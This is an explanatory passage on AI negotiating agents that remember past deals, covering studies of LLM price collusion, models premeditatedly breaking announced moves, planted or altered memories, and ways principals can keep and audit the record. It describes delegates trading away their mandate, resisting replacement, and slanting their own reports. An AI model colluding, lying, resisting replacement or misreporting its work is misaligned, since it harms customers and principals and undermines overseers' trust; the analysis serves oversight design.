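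The managers preferred to see the system's inferences as suggestions they could accept or dismiss, and Jain and colleagues let them decide. An autonomous negotiator would have to judge for itself when a lesson from an earlier deal still applied, and the agents in the trust experiment did this poorly without guidance.

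## How memory across deals can turn a delegate against its principal

The shared memory that Jain and colleagues tested at Amazon benefited the company that owned it. A delegate's memory of past deals can also benefit the counterpart, another client or the delegate itself, at the principal's expense. Researchers have measured some of these harms in people and in pricing programs. For AI negotiators, much of the case is still inferred from those results.

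### Lawyers who keep meeting each other

The two sides in a lawsuit may never deal with each other again, but their lawyers often will. In *Disputing Through Agents*, Gilson and Mnookin (1994) argue that this can help both clients. In their example, two people dispute $100. Each can hand over all the relevant information or hide the unfavourable part, in which case the other side has to spend $15 to uncover some of it. The table shows how many dollars each person ends up with, listing the first person's amount first.

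| | Second person discloses | Second person hides |
|---|---|---|
| First person discloses | 50, 50 | 15, 70 |
| First person hides | 70, 15 | 35, 35 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between the clinics and the glove supplier. Lawyers with a reputation for cooperating offer a way out. Suppose both clients have to name their lawyers at the start, and either can switch to an aggressive lawyer at no cost if the other side has hired one. After that, changing lawyers is too expensive. Hiring a cooperative lawyer is then safe. If both clients hire one, each gets $50. If only one does, that client switches to an aggressive lawyer, and each gets the $35 they would have got anyway.

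The arrangement works only if the lawyers stay cooperative. A client whose opponent is disclosing everything would gain $20 by hiding information, so the client could offer the lawyer up to $20 to cheat. A lawyer who would lose more than that in future fees will refuse.

The refusal protects the lawyer's other clients at the expense of this one. Gilson and Mnookin acknowledge that a lawyer may have to give up a lawful tactic that would help the current client, because using it would ruin the reputation that other clients rely on. Every client benefits from this firmness when hiring a lawyer, but a client who wants to cheat halfway through the case no longer does. American rules of professional conduct lean towards the client's wishes, and Gilson and Mnookin leave open how far a lawyer may resist them.

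Two lawyers who charge by the hour can also fail both their clients by dragging out a dispute, since both earn more the longer it lasts. Each client relies on their own lawyer to notice misconduct by the other lawyer, so neither client may find out. A large client can cause the opposite problem by threatening to leave unless their lawyer cheats for them.

The evidence for this is thin. Mnookin discussed the idea with 20 California family lawyers at a retreat, and five members of a specialist association later gave longer interviews. The five readily sorted their colleagues into problem-solvers and "gladiators". The problem-solvers exchanged documents informally with lawyers they trusted, and several turned away clients who wanted a fight. Gilson and Mnookin call these findings only suggestive. The interviews support the claim that such reputations exist but did not measure how often a client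 lost money because of one.

An AI service that bargains with the glove supplier on behalf of 1,000 buyers would be in much the same position as these lawyers. If the supplier has learned to trust the service, all the buyers can find good trades faster. But unlike a negotiator that works only for the clinics, the service has other clients to protect, so it may refuse to risk that trust by bluffing for the clinics, even when a bluff would get them a lower price.

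### Officials who stay in the same post

Governments have tried to prevent overly close relationships by rotating staff. In 1998 the German federal government ordered regular rotation in posts exposed to corruption. In *Staff Rotation*, Abbink (1999) tested the idea in a laboratory in Bonn, using instructions that never mentioned bribery.

In each of 30 rounds, a participant playing a firm could offer up to 9 talers, the experiment's currency, to one playing an official. Making an offer cost the firm 2 talers, and the official received three times the amount offered. The official then made either an honest decision, which paid each of them 36 talers, or a manipulated one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30. A manipulated decision also took 3 talers from each of the 16 other participants. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose everything they had earned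 and drop out.

If the firm offers 6 talers and the official manipulates the decision in return, the firm ends up with 56 − 2 − 6 = 48 talers and the official with 30 + 18 = 48, which is 12 more each than in an honest round. The others lose 48 in total. But the official would get 54 by taking the bribe and then deciding honestly, so in a single encounter the firm has little reason to expect anything for its money. If the two will meet again, the official has a reason to manipulate the decision, because another bribe may follow.

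Abbink compared pairs who stayed together for all 30 rounds, using data from an earlier experiment, with pairs that the computer reshuffled every round.

| | Same partner throughout | Reshuffled every round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered (talers) | 2.93 | 1.65 |
| Manipulated decisions | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| Average payoff per round (talers) | 29.59 | 32.22 |

Reshuffling partners reduced bribes by 44% and the frequency of manipulated decisions by two thirds. In fixed pairs, firms offered an average of 3.43 talers more after a manipulated decision than after an honest one. The difference was only 1.20 talers when partners changed, since the firm could no longer reward the official who had helped it.

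The published version, *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004), reaches the same conclusion, and later experiments mostly agree. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, participants playing officials reciprocated bribes less often when they faced strangers. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed to reciprocating bribes. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted them less often and made fewer harmful decisions.

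Abbink's participants remembered every earlier round but could not tell whom they were facing, so rotation worked by breaking up relationships. Rotation may also bring in a more honest official, whereas restarting an AI negotiator produces an exact copy. If the supplier has found something that sways one copy, it can try it on the next.

A supplier can't usefully bribe a program with money, but it could offer whatever the principal scores the program on. If the clinics judge their negotiator by how quickly it closes deals, the supplier can agree within minutes when the price is high and stall when it is low. A negotiator that learns from its own results may then learn to accept high prices. This is an inference from the experiments, which tested people rather than software.

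Rotation breaks up relationships to prevent corruption, but it can also weaken the incentive to do good work, an effect Abbink did not set out to measure. In the Zurich market, sellers delivered better quality when partners could find each other again.

### Giving up value in the present deal

Even without a bribe, a negotiator may neglect the current mandate because it is scored on a whole series of deals.

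Suppose the clinics' budget year ends in March, and the manager tells the negotiator to get the lowest possible price this quarter. The supplier would accept $4.40 a box, with 2-day delivery and payment after 10 days, a contract worth 0.70 to the clinics. The negotiator instead agrees to $4.70, which is worth 0.55, to gain the supplier's goodwill. The supplier returns the favor in June and September by accepting $4.20 instead of $4.40.

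| | March | June | September | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest available price every time | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 2.10 |
| Concession in March | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2.15 |

A negotiator scored on the total will prefer the second plan, while one scored only on the March contract will prefer the first. If the clinics buy 10,000 boxes, the concession costs $3,000 from the March budget the manager asked the negotiator to protect.

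The second plan is not always wrong. If the clinics are sure to stay with this supplier, they come out slightly ahead by the end of September. But they may have plans the negotiator doesn't know about. Let q be the probability that they will still be buying from this supplier in both later quarters, and suppose that otherwise they leave after March. The concession costs 0.15 for certain and brings in 0.20 with probability q, so it is worthwhile only if

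0.20q > 0.15

which means that q has to be above 75%. A manager who is already talking to another supplier might put q at 30%.

Ordinary limits would not catch the problem. The price is below the $4.90 cap, and the contract is better than the 0.45 that the clinics could get from the wholesaler. A manager who reads only the signed contract will see an acceptable deal and won't know that $4.40 was available. If the low price arrives in June, it will look like good bargaining.

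Equalist, the program that won a league against people by opening with a generous deal, shows that designers can build this kind of sacrifice into a negotiator. But its league scored the total over three deals, so Equalist was doing what its designers wanted. The claim that a negotiator might disloyally trade away something its current mandate told it to secure rests mainly on an argument about incentives. It has some support from pricing programs, which have learned without instructions to pass up a profit today for later ones.

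### Pricing programs that learn to avoid competition

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a market in which two programs set prices for competing firms. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate. The programs learned by trial and error, using an older method called Q-learning.

A Q-learning program keeps a table with an estimated value for each price it could charge in each situation. Here a situation is the pair of prices that the two firms charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations, and so 3,375 estimates. After each period, the program updates the estimate for the price it has just charged:

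new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate α determines how quickly new results replace old ones, and δ is the weight on the future, which the researchers set to 0.95. The programs choose prices at random at first, then increasingly choose the price with the highest estimate.

The programs usually settled on prices well above the competitive level. They earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopolist controlling both firms would make compared with normal competition.

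The profits in the model explain why this can last. By the demand formula that Calvano and colleagues used, each firm earns about 0.223 per period when both compete normally and 0.337 when both charge the monopoly price. A firm that undercuts a rival at the monopoly price earns about 0.412 for one period. If the rival responds by competing normally from then on, the condition for honesty between the clinics and their supplier applies here too:

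δ ≥ (0.412 − 0.337)/(0.412 − 0.223) ≈ 0.4

At a discount factor of δ = 0.95, undercutting is clearly a mistake if the rival notices and reacts. In practice, the programs punished price cuts only temporarily. The rival lowered its own price after a cut, and then both gradually returned to the earlier level.

The programs therefore kept prices high by remembering the rival's last price, and one period of memory was enough. When Calvano and colleagues removed that memory, the programs could no longer punish a price cut, and their extra profits almost disappeared.

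Many economists doubted that this would happen in practice, because the programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) finds that newer, faster methods can reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods. In 36% of the simulations, the programs had learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable.

Language models don't need such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices against each other for 300 periods. In each period, each copy received the prices from the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written for itself one period earlier. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation or retaliation.

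The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One repeated that long-run profit was the priority, while the other included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. Prices rose above the competitive level with both sets, and with the first, total profits came close to a monopolist's. A version of the paper from August 2026 reports that the results also hold for GPT-5.2.

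Fish and colleagues then tested whether the notes affected the prices. They took three sentences about avoiding price wars from the models' own plans, reset the simulations to an early period, and replaced a model's latest notes with one of the sentences. The model then set substantially higher prices than it had with its original notes. The record of past prices and the notes are both forms of memory. The record lets each model respond to a price cut, and the notes carry forward the aim of avoiding a price war.

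Evidence from real markets points the same way, although researchers can rarely inspect the software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a paper on collusion between different language models, describes a study in which margins at German petrol stations rose after both firms in a local duopoly had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. It also notes that collusion is harder to sustain with more firms.

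In all these cases the firms gain at their customers' expense. If the only two glove suppliers nearby both used such programs, the clinics would face higher prices, and restarting their own negotiator would not help. The firms also take on a legal risk they may not have chosen. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, an official at the US Department of Justice, as saying in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The legal cost can grow over time. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that damages, unlike a fixed fine, accumulate with the harm that high prices cause.

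Two negotiators that fell into a habit of agreeing quickly on poor terms would hurt their own principals more directly. The pricing experiments don't test this, because each program was scored on its own firm's profit and so couldn't do well while its firm did badly.

### Saying one thing and planning another

A delegate that deals repeatedly with the same party will also make promises. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether language models keep their promises and whether they make promises they already plan to break.

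Five models played the same game for ten rounds. In each round, every model first wrote down privately what it intended to do and what it would tell the others. The models then announced their intentions publicly, one after another, before each chose its actual move. After every round, the models saw what everyone had done and gave each other a trust score from 1 to 5 with a short comment. Only these scores and comments carried over into the next round's planning.

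The researchers called a broken announcement premeditated if the private plan had already differed from the announcement:

premeditation rate = broken announcements that also contradicted the plan / all broken announcements

They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in six games. In the diner's dilemma, the players split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish. In the El Farol game, going to a bar is fun only if fewer than half of the players go. In the volunteer's dilemma, one player has to make a sacrifice or everyone loses. In the weakest-link game, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort. The table shows the games in which each model, playing with copies of itself, broke its announcements least and most often.

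| | Least often | Most often |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (weakest link) | 96.7% (diner's dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (weakest link) | 61.9% (volunteer's dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (shared fishing lake) | 98.6% (El Farol) |

Models had usually planned to break their word in the games where they did so most often. In the diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 and Llama each premeditated more than 96% of their broken announcements. The clearest exception was GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma, where it premeditated only 4.5% of them.

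Models sometimes broke their announcements without hurting anyone. In the diner's dilemma, Llama models announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left all five diners better off than if they had followed their self-interest. GPT-5.2 announced the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one, and all five ended up with the poor result that theory predicts for selfish players.

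Playing repeatedly often made the models more honest. In the diner's dilemma, Claude broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, the share of announcements that Claude and GPT-5.2 broke fell from close to 100% to below 10%. Deception increased only for GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma, from 10% to more than 30%, apparently because it learned that others would volunteer. Remembering earlier rounds therefore does not generally lead to deception, but it can help a model identify whom it can exploit.

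These figures need some caution because the model wrote the private plan on request, and the plan may not reflect how it reached its decision. The researchers also asked for the intended move and the planned announcement as separate items, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Each plan and the lie that followed it fell within one round, so the experiment doesn't show a model building trust over several rounds in order to betray it later.

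The models lied to other players, not to a principal, but a lie to the supplier can still harm the clinics. If the negotiator gets a discount in March by promising a large June order that it already plans not to place, the supplier will blame the clinics. The negotiator might also mislead the clinics in its reports, but Shi and colleagues did not test that.

An honest delegate can also lose out. One Llama model among four Claude models earned an average of 0.02 per round in the diner's dilemma, while the Claude models earned 2.62 each. Llama seems to have relied on the others' announcements and adjusted its order to fit. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted all ten, even though Llama's notes recorded what the others had done. A negotiator that keeps trusting a supplier that breaks its promises may cost the clinics more than one that lies.

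### Errors, planted claims and leaks

A persistent negotiator can have the right aims and still serve its principal badly if its memory is wrong. Some errors are honest mistakes. Suppose the clinics and the supplier both play tit-for-tat in the honesty game, where mutual honesty earns each side 3 points. In spring, the clinics state their priorities honestly, but the supplier wrongly records that they exaggerated. In summer, the supplier exaggerates in return while the clinics are still honest, so the supplier gets 5 points and the clinics get 0. In autumn, the clinics retaliate while the supplier is honest, and the payoffs are reversed. This pattern repeats, so each side averages 2.5 points a deal, and neither knows that a recording error started it. A second mistake could leave both sides exaggerating every time, for 1 point each.

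Gilson and Mnookin use this problem to explain why litigation is so hostile even though most lawyers say they fight only when the other side starts it. They cite a computer tournament in which players sometimes misread each other's moves. A more forgiving strategy won, while tit-for-tat, which had won an earlier tournament without such errors, came eighth out of 13.

Other entries are correct when the negotiator writes them but become wrong later. A note that the supplier never goes below $4.40 is out of date once the price of rubber falls. AgentFO2, a program that competed in the tournaments between negotiating programs, may be an example, because its results got worse as it gained experience with its opponents.

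A stored number can also be accurate but easy to misread. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played the diner's dilemma together, their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to about 4.0 out of 5, but their payoffs did not improve. Both kept ordering the expensive dish but began to announce it truthfully. A manager who saw the trust score of 4 might conclude that the two were cooperating more, when they had only become more predictable.

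A negotiator can also record a counterpart's false claim about the past, such as an invented price increase. A delegate that starts each deal without memory loses money once if it believes the claim. But if a persistent negotiator records the claim as fact without noting who made it, it will find the claim in its own records the next year.

Two experiments show that language models act on altered memories. Fish and colleagues replaced a model's notes, and its prices went up. Liu and colleagues replaced real rounds in models' memory of a trust game with invented ones, and the models then cooperated much more. In both experiments, the researchers edited the memory directly. A supplier would first have to get the negotiator to accept its claim, and neither team measured how often that would succeed.

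In a leak, the information is correct but reaches the wrong party. Suppose one company provides negotiating software to both the clinics and the supplier and keeps a shared memory for all its customers. The clinics' negotiator has recorded that the wholesaler's terms are worth 0.45 to them. If the supplier's negotiator can use that note, it can work out that the clinics will pay up to $4.90 for gloves with fast delivery and fast payment. The leak could cost the clinics 40 cents a box compared with a contract at $4.50.

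The clinics can lose the money even if the software never reveals the note itself. This happens if the supplier's negotiator refuses every offer below $4.90 with unusual confidence.

Jain and colleagues tested a system at Amazon whose purpose was to pass one manager's lessons to another. Doing the same between companies that compete or bargain with each other would be a breach of confidence. The likelihood of such a breach depends on how the provider separates its customers' memories, which the Amazon test did not cover.

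### Aims that outlast the session

The most serious worry is that a negotiator might acquire aims of its own that continue after each deal. This worry comes from how developers would train it. To make a negotiator good at long relationships, a developer would reward it for its total result over many deals, perhaps over eight quarters. Training would then favour any behaviour that raises the total, including giving something up in March to gain more in June.

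A negotiator that cares about June can still be loyal to the clinics, since they care about June too. But training rewards results, and it is hard to tell from results which motive produced them. One negotiator might concede in March because it wants the clinics to do well over two years, and another because it wants a strong position with the supplier for itself. Both would get the same score as long as the two aims led to the same contracts.

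A negotiator scored over a series of deals may also have a reason to avoid being replaced. Suppose it collects 0.65 for each contract and nothing after the clinics replace it. With five quarterly contracts left, keeping its position is worth 3.25, far more than it could gain from a better price in any single deal. Gilson and Mnookin describe a similar effect with lawyers. A client pays for a lawyer to learn the details of a case and loses that knowledge by hiring someone else, so changing lawyers becomes more expensive as the case goes on. A negotiator that keeps years of history in notes only it can interpret would be expensive to replace for the same reason, whether or not it planned this.

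The main reply is that storing facts is different from having goals. The experiments by Calvano and colleagues offer some support, because they varied memory and concern for the future separately and found that memory did little harm without much concern for the future. Programs with both earned more than 80% of the extra profit available from collusion. When the researchers kept the memory but lowered the weight on the future from 0.95 to 0.35, that share fell to 16%, little more than the coarse set of prices would produce by itself.

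These programs are far simpler than a language model, and the researchers could set a number for how much weight the programs gave the future. A language model has no such setting. Fish and colleagues report that their models still kept prices high when instructed to discount the future, so an instruction in the mandate may not be enough to make a model short-sighted.

The reply also assumes that the memory contains only facts. The models in that experiment started afresh each period and knew about the past only from the records and notes they received. Those notes included plans, and when the researchers replaced a plan, the next copy set its prices to fit the new one. A note that the supplier values early payment is information about the supplier, but an instruction to go easy on the supplier until autumn gives the next delegate an aim that the clinics may never have approved. A series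 of short-lived delegates could pursue a long-term aim through such notes even if none of them had any interest in the future.

Calvano and colleagues gave their programs a long-term objective, and Fish and colleagues told their models to maximise profit in the long run, so neither experiment involved a system that had developed a hidden aim of its own. The claim that a negotiator could come to work for its own future still rests on argument. That argument is stronger for a negotiator trained on long series of deals than for one that only has access to old invoices.

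## Keeping the record with the principal

A negotiator that leaves notes for its successor can pass on a plan its principal never approved. If the principal keeps the record instead, the clinics' purchasing manager decides which notes each new delegate receives. This arrangement makes sense if most of what memory contributes can be written down.

### What a file can hold

A counterpart model is the easiest thing to write down because it can be as short as one line, such as "The supplier gives way on delivery before payment." ChargingBoul led the rerun of the 2022 tournament with two stored numbers per opponent.

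The principal can even take the calculation out of the delegate's hands. In one of the methods that Sarker and colleagues tested, the language model only counted good and bad conduct by each party, and a fixed rule turned the counts into a trust score:

trust = (good + 1)/(good + bad + 2)

Here "good" and "bad" are running totals that gradually give less weight to older evidence. Totals of 3 good and 1 bad give a score of 4/6, or 0.67. In 15 of 16 comparisons, agents using these scores and agents whose model had worked out the scores itself did not differ significantly in agreement rate or in what the honest parties gained.

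A delegate may still misuse a correct file, as the models that Cosentino and colleagues tested often did. When only the seller of a car had a ranked list of what the other side wanted, the seller's average utility was 0.40 and the buyer's was 0.72, compared with 0.45 and 0.65 when neither side had a list. The seller's loss is small enough to be chance, but the buyer clearly gained from the seller's list. The clinics' manager should therefore turn the record into instructions, such as "offer payment after 10 days only in return for 2-day delivery". Given the influence of opening offers, the manager might also write the first offer into the mandate. Cosentino and colleagues did not test either step, and when they made the models state their trades, it did not help.

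A file can also hold promises and favours, if someone records what the two sides agreed. A delegate with the file can then check a supplier's claim that the clinics accepted a 5% increase last quarter. If a favour was vague, the manager should ask the supplier what it expects in return and record the answer.

Tuned tactics can go into the file when they are settings, such as how late to concede. If a developer has trained a tactic into the model, the manager can't read or edit it and can only choose whether to keep using that version. Losing tuned tactics may do little harm, since only five of the 11 learning programs in the 2022 tournament ranked lower after Renting wiped their storage.

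A reputation stays with the principal's name, as it did for the postcard dealer on eBay, so a new delegate inherits it even without a file. The file needs a warning about that reputation only if it is bad.

Rapport is the hardest thing to pass on. The manager can note that the supplier's sales manager dislikes being rushed, but writing that down won't make the sales manager like the next delegate. A restarted program at least has the same manner as the one before it, so the sales manager may notice less change than with a new human buyer.

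### The 2021 league

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition tried a similar separation in 2021. Every program negotiated with every opponent on the same fixed set of scenarios, and many sessions ran at the same time. A program that could read its notes freely might have learned about a scenario from one opponent and used that against another.

To prevent this, Renting explains, the organisers kept each program's settings, which determined how it bargained, separate from its observations. Each new copy of the program received the settings when it started. During a session, the copy could save observations but not change the settings, and the organisers shut it down at the end. Once all sessions on a scenario had finished, the program could read its observations and revise its settings in a learning phase. New copies then used the revised settings in the next round of negotiations.

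For the clinics, the observations would be the delegate's session report, the settings would be the mandate and the file, and the learning phase would be the manager's review between quarters. If a supplier misleads the delegate in March, the false information goes into the report, but the manager sees it before it can affect the June session. The manager can also test revised instructions in mock sessions before using them. In the league, by contrast, nobody had to approve a program's revisions.

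Only two of the league's eight entries learned. Renting writes that this ruled out any meaningful analysis of learning, and that in retrospect the structure was too complex for participants. So the league showed that the separation can be built, but not whether it leads to better or worse deals. The simpler 2022 league drew far more learning programs, but the organisers had also switched the default programming language from Java to Python, which may have attracted some of the extra entrants.

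Much of the complexity came from keeping a contest fair, which the clinics do not have to do. But they would need somebody to do the review, and a busy purchasing department may skip it, just as most of the teams skipped the learning.

### When a loan officer leaves

Banks have long risked losing knowledge when the person who holds it leaves. Drexler and Schoar (2014), in *Do Relationships Matter?*, studied small-business lending at BancoEstado in Chile. (This is the economist Alejandro Drexler, not Eric Drexler, who wrote *Reframing Superintelligence*.) Their data cover 187,000 clients and 480 loan officers from 2006 to 2008. The officers visited businesses, estimated what each client could repay and gave advice, and much of what they learned never went into the bank's records.

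Drexler and Schoar compared what happened to clients when their officer left for different reasons. An officer who fell seriously ill had no time to brief a replacement. One who resigned usually gave a few weeks' notice and had a reputation to protect in a small job market. Officers going on maternity leave had months to prepare, while dismissed officers had little reason to help. The table shows the percentage-point change in a client's monthly probability of each event.

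| Reason for absence | Officers | New loan from the bank | Loan from another bank | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illness | 32 | −1.19 | +2.15 | +0.95 |
| Maternity leave | 33 | −1.03 | +0.21 | +0.76 |
| Dismissal | 26 | −1.77 | −1.13 | +0.92 |
| Resignation | 15 | −0.67 | −0.30 | +1.16 |

BancoEstado's clients normally had about a 6% chance of getting a new loan in any month, and a loan officer's illness cut that chance by a fifth. Other banks were willing to lend to many of these clients, which suggests that the clients were still good customers and that BancoEstado had lost the knowledge it needed to recognize this.

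Drexler and Schoar conclude that a handover works when the person leaving has both the time and a reason to cooperate. But with only 15 resignations, the estimated drop of 0.67 points has a 95% confidence interval from a drop of about 1.5 to a rise of about 0.1. That range includes the effect of illness, so the data can't show that clients of officers who resigned did any better than clients of officers who fell ill.

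Differences between clients give better evidence that records can replace a person. When an officer fell ill, new loans fell less than half as much for clients with bigger loans or high credit scores. The replacement could judge these clients from figures the bank already had.

Missed payments rose after every kind of departure, including resignations. Drexler and Schoar suggest that clients felt less loyalty to the replacement, though after resignations the rise may only reflect a period of adjustment. If loyalty is the reason, even a replacement who had been well briefed on the facts did not inherit the relationship with the client.

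Officers about to go on maternity leave seem to have worked around the problem by arranging credit in advance. Their clients applied for more loans in the month before the leave began. The clinics could do the same with anything that is hard to explain in a file. If a delegate and the supplier have reached an informal understanding, they can put it in the contract before the session ends.

### When the delegate writes the report

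A file also depends on honest reporting, and people tend to hide bad news about their own work. In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) studied 100 loan officers at a multinational bank in Argentina, who managed loans to 1,248 firms. The officers rated each firm's default risk every month. They had also recommended how much to lend, so a bad rating reflected badly on them.

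The bank's policy was to move officers to different firms after three years. An officer who had worked with a firm for 33 months had a 58% chance of losing it within the next three months. Hertzberg and colleagues checked how well the bank's ratings predicted defaults as the three-year mark approached, after allowing for the ratings other banks gave the same firms.

At the end of the second year, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1, the safest rating, so the distinction did not help the bank judge risk. At the end of the third year, firms rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default. The ratings also improved when the officer ended up staying, so the prospect of a successor was enough to improve them. In the version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010, Hertzberg and colleagues also report that officers who expected rotation were more accurate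 in their reports.

The officers had good reason to worry about a successor. Those who downgraded a firm in the third year later managed about 15% fewer firms, but the damage was two to four times larger when a successor revealed the problem. A separate rating that a computer calculated from accounts, past repayments and collateral showed no such pattern. The clinics should therefore take as much of the file as they can from invoices and delivery receipts rather than from the delegate's own account.

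Rotation had the opposite effect where a successor couldn't check the work. In *Costs of Job Rotation*, Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020) examined 43,771 one-year crop loans from an Indian bank, which also moved its officers after about three years. The farmers kept no accounts and paid no income tax, so officers had to rely on their judgement of each borrower. Loans that officers made in the last six months of their expected posting were 10% more likely to default than earlier ones. The figure was 18% for the last three months and 22% for the last month.

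Bhowal and colleagues argue that loan officers took less care over loans that would fall due under a successor, because the bank couldn't tell which officer was to blame. But the same officers became less willing to lend to people with past defaults, which a successor could easily look up.

A delegate that shuts down after every session is always in the position of a loan officer in their last month, except that it has no career to protect, so it may not care who gets the blame. But if the clinics choose between versions of the software using session reports, or a developer trains on those reports, that selection or training will favour delegates that make their own deals look good. The clinics can reduce this risk by scoring a delegate on what happens after the contract is signed, such as whether the gloves arrive on time.

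### A sample record for the glove contract

*TradeWar* (2026), a benchmark in which language-model agents negotiate trade, stores this kind of follow-up. Each record lists the counterpart, the proposed terms, whether the parties signed and what happened after settlement. When an agent plans a new negotiation, the software selects records about the same partner and product and ranks them by results, so a promise the partner kept counts for more than recent talk. Fixed rules, not the language model, update the numbers.

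The clinics' file for a June session might look like this:

| Entry | Evidence | What the delegate receives |
|---|---|---|
| Last four prices: $4.60, $4.55, $4.50, $4.50 | Invoices | The full entry |
| Three deliveries on time, one two days late | Warehouse receipts | The full entry |
| The supplier gives way on delivery before payment | Log of offers | An instruction to trade fast payment for fast delivery |
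| The supplier rushed 200 boxes in January at no charge. In return, the clinics will excuse one delivery up to five days late | Emails between the two managers | The full entry |
| "Our costs are up 6%" | The supplier's claim, unchecked | The entry, marked as a claim |
| The sales manager felt rushed in March | Phone call | An instruction to allow more time |
| The wholesaler's terms are worth 0.45 to the clinics | Written quote | A price limit only |
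| The clinics may change supplier in autumn | Manager's plan | Nothing |
| The supplier may be short of cash | A buyer's guess | Nothing |

A manager can prevent a delegate from leaking information by withholding it, but the delegate's price limit reveals some of that information. A delegate that may pay up to $4.90 for fast delivery and fast payment effectively knows the manager's reservation value for those terms. The manager could instead set the limit at $4.60 and have the delegate ask before going higher.

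Withholding information from a delegate can also lead it to mislead the supplier unknowingly. If the delegate doesn't know that the clinics may leave in autumn, it might sincerely say that they plan to stay. The mandate should therefore forbid statements about future orders.

The accounts office enters prices and the warehouse enters delivery dates. The delegate may propose an entry in its session report, but the purchasing manager decides whether to add it. Any entry that commits the clinics to something, such as excusing a late delivery, also needs a second person's approval. The manager keeps old versions and gives each estimate an expiry date, so that a note about the supplier's costs is not still in use years later.

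### A persistent negotiator under another name?

If the clinics' file contains every offer, note and plan from the last three years, and each new delegate reads all of it, the delegate's behaviour depends on past deals much as a persistent negotiator's does. Restarting the delegate then changes very little, so it would be misleading to call it "fresh".

A manager who controls the file can read it before each session, find a note such as "go easy on the supplier until autumn", and ask who authorised it. If the file wrongly lists $4.70 as the supplier's lowest price, the manager can correct it without retraining the delegate. The manager can also leave out old grievances or start a delegate with no file. A delegate can't count on its notes reaching the next delegate, so it has more difficulty carrying out a plan over several deals.

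The manager has less control over what happens within a session, such as a concession the delegate makes to win the supplier's goodwill. The negotiating platform should therefore save every offer, so that the manager doesn't have to rely on the delegate's summary.

The file doesn't need every detail to be useful. The trust scores that Sarker and colleagues tested were only a few numbers, yet they led to more deals when agents had guidance on using them.

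### Where control of the file breaks down

A manager can control a file only if someone reads it. A department with 200 suppliers and quarterly contracts has 800 files a year to check. At 15 minutes each, that takes 200 hours, which is realistic for one-page records but not for full transcripts. If the files grow, approval will become a formality. Another reason to keep them short is that long histories can make language models less cooperative.

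Someone has to shorten the record, though, and the delegate is the obvious candidate. It would then choose what the manager sees, and could leave out a better offer it passed up or describe a poor deal as the best available. The clinics could instead have a different system write the summary from the saved offers. That works for prices and dates but less well for judgements such as "the supplier was close to walking out", which are as hard to check as the Indian officers' opinions of farmers. If the second system is a copy of the same model, it may also repeat the delegate's mistakes.

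False entries are most dangerous when each new file builds on the last. The supplier's claim about its costs starts out marked as a claim. If a system rewrites the summary every quarter and has a 10% chance each time of dropping the words "the supplier says", the chance that they survive two years of rewrites is 0.9⁸, or 43%. By then, the file would more likely than not present the claim as a fact. The clinics can avoid this by keeping the original entries unchanged and writing every summary from them rather than from the previous summary.

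Deleting a false entry may not undo its effects. If the file wrongly listed the supplier's lowest price as $4.70, the clinics may have paid $4.75 in the two quarters since. The invoices are genuine, and the next delegate may take them as evidence that the supplier won't accept less. To check whether it would, the manager could occasionally send a delegate without the price history and see what price it gets.
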